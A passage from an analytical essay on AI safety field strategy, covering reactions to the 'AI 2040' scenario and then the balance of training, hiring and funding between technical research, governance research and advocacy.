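Policy specialists liked the level of detail in *AI 2040*. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Kokotajlo on Lawfare's podcast that it is easy to publish an idea and leave the rest to policymakers. He praised the paper's "scenario scrutiny", which means working through a plan year by year to see where it fails, and said he would assign *AI 2040* to his students. Charlie Bullock, who works on AI legislation, also liked the piece but joked about its format, saying he wanted to open his next draft bill with a 25,000-word novella set in late Victorian London. Zvi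 Mowshowitz collected Bullock's comment and dozens of other reactions.

Others asked who the AI Futures Project's scenario was for. In the forum discussion, one reader doubted that working politicians would finish a document that mentions "acausal trade", an idea from decision theory about bargaining with people one can't contact. Toby Tremlett, who had started the discussion, guessed that politicians' staff would read it, and that it would make its authors more likely to be asked for advice. He doubted that Senator Bernie Sanders would have interviewed Kokotajlo if *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, hadn't existed.

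Some readers who objected on political grounds thought America would never agree to the plan, and others thought China wouldn't. Yishan, one of the critics Mowshowitz collected, argued that China might accept equality in AI but never a deal that preserved an American lead. Another critic added that America would insist on such a deal. Kyle Corbitt, a software entrepreneur, didn't think Canadian voters would welcome thousands of Chinese data centres, particularly if China had chosen Canada because America could easily bomb them. Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, thought the controls on computing violated the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. He thought the plan would lead to authoritarian rule, though he accepted that it was meant to prevent it. Many of the people who called the plan politically naive don't work in politics either.

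Séb Krier leads policy development on human-level AI at Google DeepMind. By Mowshowitz's account, he rejected the idea of a grand plan and preferred to muddle through. Krier thought people's reactions depended less on how powerful they expect AI to become than on whether they most fear AIs, companies or governments taking too much power. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disagreed. He thought the detractors' position made sense if AI remains an ordinary technology but no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030. Buterin wasn't sure which was true, so he suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz liked this in theory but asked who would make such an agreement and who would keep it.

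Advocates had the opposite complaint. Soares called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted the plan would work. He hoped that attempting it would produce enough frightening evidence for governments to shut down AI development instead.

Some of these criticisms got better answers than others. Richard Ngo, who had helped to improve the plan, complained that readers couldn't tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates them. Ngo also disliked the talk of a race with China, and Larsen said that this is how people in Washington think. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, warned that all the new data centres would allow very rapid AI progress if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo largely conceded the danger, guessing that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research about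 ten times as fast, but noted that the plan provides for destroying the new centres. He answered doubts about whether anyone would adopt the plan by saying that it's still good to recommend what would work, even to people who probably won't listen.

That answer is reasonable for a governance researcher, but would be a poor one for a practitioner with a bill to pass this year. Political limits also change. In January 2020 almost nobody expected the American government to close much of the economy within weeks and send people money to stay at home. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends preparing for such moments by drafting rules that have no chance today. Leicht has warned against counting on wake-up calls, because some people who think they are ready for one aren't. Leicht has also doubted that the conditions for preventive international agreements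 will ever be met. Both can be right, because a finished draft is useful in a crisis, but lawmakers may still rush through a law unrelated to the draft.

Kokotajlo himself also had a possible regret about the scenario's order of events. In it, America passes a modest transparency law and then does nothing serious until it has a deal with China. By August 2026, a month after publication, he thought this was backwards. He told Frazier that voters want regulation for their own reasons, and that China is more likely to sign once America has begun to apply a good version of the rules at home.

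## What does this mean for training, hiring and funding?

People who run training programmes, hire staff or fund work can't wait until everyone agrees how hard alignment is. In early 2026 many of the field's leaders thought the next recruit or dollar should go to policy work. The training and hiring figures give that view some support, but the funding figures are too vague to show how far donors have followed it.

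### What the leaders said

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, for leaders of work on dangers that could kill or permanently disempower humanity. In February 2026 its organisers surveyed the people due to attend, and later published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

In one survey question, respondents chose up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (pressing companies to behave differently) and relations between America and China. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents, or about nine people.

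One critic said the organisers had mostly invited people who share the outlook of a few offices in Berkeley and Oxford, and guessed that this outlook accounts for about 30% of thinking in the field. The critic also objected that the organisers had given attendees memos by some of that circle's most respected members before polling them and reporting that leaders agreed. An organiser replied that a summit on existential risk will naturally attract people who worry about it. The organiser added that attendees' own votes had soon decided which memos got prominence, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading any, though the data on this was incomplete.

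The complaint about memos mainly concerned a different result, the strong wish to do more about people using AI to seize power, so it gives little reason to doubt the enthusiasm for advocacy. The selection of attendees is a bigger problem. Another reader named five groups that a fair sample would need, including MIRI's circle, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. The published results also don't include how many attendees worked in policy, so readers can't treat the ranking as technical researchers' judgment of their own field.

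The critic also objected to a question about whether to direct more or less effort to each kind of risk "on the current margin". Some respondents may have wanted more effort on everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to cut something. That ambiguity could explain why respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI. The lean came almost entirely from those who expected human-level AI after 2032. The question about sub-fields is less open to this objection because everyone had the same three votes, but a respondent who thought technical research was the fourth most urgent place for new money could not record that view.

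Someone can also rank a field low for new money and still think highly of its work. Suppose that each doubling of a field's staff adds the same amount of value. The value of the next recruit is then proportional to the field's importance divided by the number of people already in it. If technical research has an importance of 3 and 600 people, the next researcher adds 3/600, or 0.005. If advocacy has an importance of 1 and 60 people, the next advocate adds 1/60, or about 0.017. Someone who believed these invented numbers would think technical research three times as important as advocacy, but would still send new recruits to advocacy until it had 200 people.

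### More trainees than supervisors

The training programmes have been producing a very different mix of people from the one the leaders asked for. Newcomers usually enter the field through a fellowship, often about three months long, in which they do a project with a mentor. There are three estimates of how many people these programmes train each year. The first and third come from field-builders announcing a new programme for non-researchers in April 2026. The second comes from *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of everything its author could find on hiring from roughly the previous three years.

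| Programmes | How many | Fellows a year | Where the count overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research fellowships | About 20 | 2,000–2,500 | Includes governance programmes, such as those of the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
| Governance and policy fellowships | 15–20 | Perhaps the mid-hundreds | Probably includes programmes from both other rows |
| Non-research programmes | About 7 | About 300 | Includes policy placements in Washington and Brussels, but also journalism and start-up programmes |

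Adding the rows would count some people twice, and subtracting one from another wouldn't give the number of technical fellows. The middle figure is only Zurek's best guess. Still, if only half of the research fellows want technical jobs, one year's intake is larger than the whole technical field that McAleese counted in 2025.

The field can't employ everyone who wants to work in it, more because it lacks supervisors than because it lacks money. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly on the technical side, who said they were short of senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations hire people who need hardly any supervision. They rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor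 says their students are brilliant".

AI is making this worse for beginners. Experienced engineers notice when an AI has designed a program badly and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accept the result and leave someone else to rewrite it. The organisations Teichman spoke to expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to run experiments.

This helps explain why technical research ranked tenth. A new programme for junior researchers would add people to a queue, whereas one that trained mentors or research managers could shorten it. Zurek points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so the job is a sensible move for some people already in the field. Many technical fellowships accept under 3% of applicants. With little effort, they could waste fewer good ones by at least telling rejected applicants who met the standard that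 they had done so, and listing similar programmes that are still open.

### Why policy jobs are harder to fill

A technical fellow can often do useful work from any city with an internet connection, but policy work is tied to places and legal systems. According to Zurek, someone who wants to influence American policy usually has to live in Washington for at least part of the year, and someone working on European rules probably has to be in Brussels. Zurek adds that government posts may require citizenship or a security clearance, and that some require a degree in law or policy.

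These requirements shrink a pool quickly. For example, if 80 of 200 able fellows are American and half of those 80 would move to Washington, 40 remain. If a quarter of the 40 have the degree a particular office requires, that office has ten candidates before it assesses whether they would be good at the job. Several governance fellowships have left places empty despite plenty of applications, which Zurek takes as a possible sign that too few applicants meet the basic requirements. This is only weak evidence, since technical programmes leave places empty too.

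Policy knowledge is also hard to get from books. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, what regulators can do or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Someone could learn those facts in a week or two, but it takes longer to learn when to raise a proposal, whom to tell first, and how to keep working with an official who has removed its best clause. A researcher trained to drop a claim when the control experiment fails may find it strange that getting 40% of what they wanted in a bill counts as a success.

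Zurek cites unpublished evidence that policy organisations particularly want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. People with both kinds of knowledge are scarce because each takes years to acquire, and the field is so young that few have had time for both. There is very little public evidence about whom policy organisations need. Teichman did few governance interviews, and Zurek, who had been in the field for four months, found almost nothing that these organisations had published on the question. A think tank could improve the evidence quite a lot by publishing why its last three hiring searches failed.

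### Retrain researchers or recruit from politics?

Employers could hire people who understand AI and teach them politics, or do the reverse. In online discussions, people with hiring experience have defended both approaches.

One hiring manager would have chosen a former MATS fellow over an applicant with a business degree to lead a technical team. The hiring manager had taught researchers to manage people but couldn't teach managers enough about the technical work to set priorities. A mathematician who had been a civil servant agreed, having once taught maths to non-technical staff at a charity and seen all of them drop out.

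A manager at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects thought a good programme manager could learn a new field in two or three weeks. One of the field-builders replied that it can take months, because newcomers tend to arrive with the wrong idea of what AI safety people are trying to do, and staff at a small organisation must make strategic judgements every week. Zurek's review suggested that there are hardly any experienced field-builders outside AI safety, which astonished one reader. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has been organising people for more than 130 years, and unions, churches and health campaigns employ thousands of organisers.

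These people were mostly talking about managers, not lobbyists or officials, but their reasons also apply to those jobs if one considers what each job requires when things go wrong. An evaluator in a government institute has to notice when a setup error has helped a model pass a test, so employers should hire a technical person and teach them how a ministry works. An advocate has to notice when a senator's aide has stopped listening, which is a reason to hire someone from politics and teach them enough about AI to answer the aide's next question and know when to call a researcher.

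Recruiting from politics is risky because someone who doesn't share the organisation's worries may drop the difficult part of its message as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Zurek says that organisations hiring for operations usually have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the mission. When a researcher retrains, the field loses their research, but how much that matters depends on the researcher. If a few researchers produce most of the value, as Larsen and colleagues believed, a junior who can't find a supervisor can retrain with little loss to themselves or the field.

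Pairing a technical person with a policy specialist may work better than hiring either alone. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that more and more technical people are moving to advocacy organisations, and that they often do very well alongside a colleague who knows more about institutions and less about AI. This is the impression of someone who employs such people, not a measured result. But it fits the hiring evidence, because two people with half the skills each are much easier to find than one person with both.

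### Together or apart?

If pairing technical researchers with policy specialists works, future members of both groups should probably meet before they need each other's help. Their training doesn't have to be the same throughout, because an interpretability researcher has little use for parliamentary procedure and a legislative aide won't have to debug a training run.

A short course for both technical and policy recruits is worthwhile. Teichman recommends that all well-rounded researchers learn something about forecasting, the economics of computing power and which dangers are plausible. Policy recruits need much the same knowledge. Wei Dai noticed in 2019 that each group was relying on the other for something the other wasn't planning to do, and a shared course would also help with that.

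After that, the most useful policy training is work inside a real policy process, such as in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank. Teichman's interviewees wanted this for governance fellows and considered it far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. The technical equivalent is working in a large shared codebase, which is also hard to imitate in a classroom.

The two groups could still share a few exercises. A technical fellow and a policy fellow might spend a week drafting the incident rule from the earlier example. The technical fellow would find incidents that the definition missed, and the policy fellow would explain why a ministry couldn't enforce a longer one. The resulting rule would be mediocre, but both fellows would have a much better idea of when to ask each other for help.

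Some organisations are combining the two kinds of work permanently. FAR.AI, the technical group that Adam Gleave founded, plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to start a technical governance division. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the division will work with government AI institutes, think tanks and policymakers in Britain, America and the European Union. It's too early to say whether officials will find its work more useful than that of separate think tanks.

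### Do placement programmes work?

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical and other expertise in American policy jobs, and Talos does something similar for European policy. It is hard to find good public figures on how many technical people such programmes have placed, how long they stayed and what they changed.

ML4Good has run more than 20 technical bootcamps in ten countries. Its founder, who also wrote *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, says that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in AI safety, some of them at the European AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. MATS reports a higher proportion, but it is among the hardest programmes to get into: 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded an organisation. Neither programme's figures separate government jobs from other jobs.

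Both programmes choose people who already want this kind of work, so some of them would have found it anyway. A programme with more good applicants than places could find out how many by admitting the strongest, drawing lots among the next 40 for 20 places, and comparing the jobs of those who won and lost the draw two years later. With such small numbers, only a large difference would be convincing, but several programmes could pool their results.

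The AI Security Institute, with its Zero Energy test, is better evidence that technical people can be useful in government once they are hired. But it is an unusual employer because it was set up for technical work, so its recruits join other technical people. An engineer who is the only technical person in a legislator's office has to explain technical matters to everyone else, and may have no colleague who can check those explanations.

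Placements can also cause political trouble. In 2023 a critical Politico article reported that Horizon was using Open Philanthropy money to pay the salaries of fellows in congressional offices that worked on AI. Such arrangements are legal and fairly common in Washington, where scientific societies have sponsored fellows since the 1970s. They look worse when the donor has strong views on the laws those offices are writing. If programs disclose their funders, reporters will have less to uncover, though some critics will still object.

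### Three researchers for every advocate

The argument that policy itself has the wrong mix of people comes mainly from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. In 2025 he counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent governance researchers in America and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

Green-Lowe took his data from organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people with titles such as "communications director" as advocates. He divided managers' and support staff's time between the two categories. He left out technical researchers, government employees and most professors. He didn't publish the list, because some organisations prefer not to be known for working on AI risk, but he offered to show it to people with a good reason to check it.

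Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the result, since most of the field's large donors had declined to fund his group. He left its ten staff out of the count because he expected them to have to find other jobs soon. If all ten had been advocates, including them would have lowered the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 3.1. Many researchers also talk to officials, so he supposed that they spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which gave a ratio of just under three. Different snap judgements about who belongs on the list could change the ratio again, but it would take a great many errors to make the two groups equal. McAleese's worldwide list also has a small share of advocates.

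Green-Lowe uses the analogy of a building site to argue how AI policy should divide its people between roles. With 1,000 builders, it makes sense to employ a surveyor, because a better layout helps all of them. With one carpenter and five surveyors, a sixth surveyor is nearly useless, and it would be worth spending six months teaching one of the five to hammer. He thinks the builders in AI policy are the people who persuade officials. Drafting a bill is one step removed from that work, commenting on other people's proposals is two, and general theory is three. He would put 10–20% of the field on drafting and most of the rest on advocacy.

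He also had first-hand evidence that simple conversations were not taking place. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a member's district office asked him for something explaining what a data centre is.

One weakness of the building-site comparison is that a survey is useful on only one site, whereas any number of people can use the same paper or model bill, including legislators in all 50 states and officials in other countries. Green-Lowe also left officials out of his count, although he puts government at the centre of the work. A researcher who answers a civil servant's question about the word "serious" has helped a builder without any advocate in between. This is a better defence of practical research than of theory, and Green-Lowe would probably accept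 much of it, since he wants researchers to write things that officials could act on.

One reader objected that the field still lacks good enough answers. Another defended technical research because companies could adopt a cheap solution to alignment without anyone having to overcome their lobbying. Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about technical research. He objects to the balance within policy work, so people who quote his ratio as a reason to stop funding alignment have misunderstood it.

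By 2026 the field-builders who counted the fellowships were also making a broader version of the claim. They wrote that the field now has more good technical and policy ideas ready to use than it has the coordination and political will to carry out. They were recruiting for a programme to train organisers, so they had a stake in this too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* proposes at least as many advocates as governance researchers, and perhaps three times as many. On Green-Lowe's figures, reaching equal numbers through retraining alone would mean turning about 73 of the 202 researchers into advocates, and reaching three to one would mean retraining about 138.

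A commenter on the post doubted that current best practices are good enough to justify so much advocacy. The post's author replied that measures such as incident reports and outside evaluations are also how people would discover that the rest isn't working. That is a good answer for those measures, but it works less well for a treaty that depends on inspection equipment nobody has finished building, because the engineering problem is still unsolved.

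Some research would also make the advocates more effective. The post reports that ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective kinds of persuasion tested, moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A policy advocate replied with results from a trial earlier in 2026 that compared messages about 11 harms from AI among about 3,500 people. People raised job losses first, but messages about job losses were among the least effective at getting them to act. An organisation that hired 50 advocates to talk about jobs without knowing this could waste much of their time.

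### Where does the money go?

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of AI safety grants between technical and policy work for 2025 or 2026, but the totals are clearer. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to donors, lists about $570 million given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Many entries are best guesses, a few are missing for 2025, and some money is counted twice because one fund gives to another. Even so, the total has probably more than doubled in a year.

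Most of the funding comes from one donor. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It gives no figure for policy. Subtracting the $351 million from the $409 million that Manifund lists for Coefficient in 2025 would not give the policy total, because Manifund's figure comes from a public database that covers different categories and omits some big grants.

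The named grants suggest that the largest sums go to technical work. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. The Resolution grant would pay for 80 grants at the top of that range for a year. But Coefficient also funds policy in other ways, and in 2026 it hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so its total funding for technical and policy work probably differs by less than these grants do.

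Other donors lean towards policy. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities. The Astralis Foundation, which hopes to reach about $100 million in 2026, focuses on safety and governance in Europe and on cooperation with Asia, including China. The OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI and would be an awkward funder for anyone lobbying to restrict the company. Coefficient has tried to avoid a similar problem. According to Manifund, Coefficient normally donates the shares from its investments in AI safety companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

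### Research or advocacy?

Budgets are growing so fast that donors mostly don't have to take money from researchers to pay for advocates, so lack of money won't be a convincing reason if advocacy is still small at the end of the year. If an advocate costs $250,000 a year, including an office and support, doubling the number Green-Lowe counted would cost about $14 million, or 1.4% of what Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026.

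Legal limits and staff shortages are more serious obstacles. American private foundations generally can't earmark grants for lobbying, and public charities can do only a limited amount of it, so advocates need more money from individuals and from organisations with a different legal status. Donors are also short of staff. Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. If they handled all the money expected in 2026, each would have to place roughly $30–60 million. A grantmaker can place that much in one large technical grant, while a $500,000 grant to a new campaign group may need almost as much checking. This favours big research organisations even if nobody dislikes advocacy.

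Green-Lowe also blames the grantmakers' backgrounds. On the main donors' AI safety teams, he found about four people with an academic style of work for every political advocate, and nobody who had made grants at an ordinary foundation. His main criticism was that the five largest institutional donors judged most governance applications without written criteria. He sent them a draft, and says that none of their corrections changed this point. He had spent five years running competitions for homelessness grants, in which every applicant could see how many points each result would earn. He wants AI safety donors to score applications similarly, though he would let them overrule a score if they wrote down why.

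By contrast, one grantmaker told Zurek that experience in advocacy teaches less than people expect, because results come slowly and advocates disagree about which of their actions helped. This person had become a grantmaker early in their career, so they had some reason to think experience overrated, but the point about slow feedback is correct. Many groups can claim credit when a bill passes, and any of them can say the outcome would have been worse without their work if it fails.

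But slow feedback is a reason to write down criteria before making a grant. A donor could ask an advocacy group to name the officials it wants to persuade and what it expects them to do within a year, such as asking a question at a hearing or sponsoring an amendment. A governance researcher could name the office that has asked for the paper. Meetings alone would be a poor criterion, since they are easy to arrange. At the end of the year, the donor could call a few of those officials and ask what they remember.
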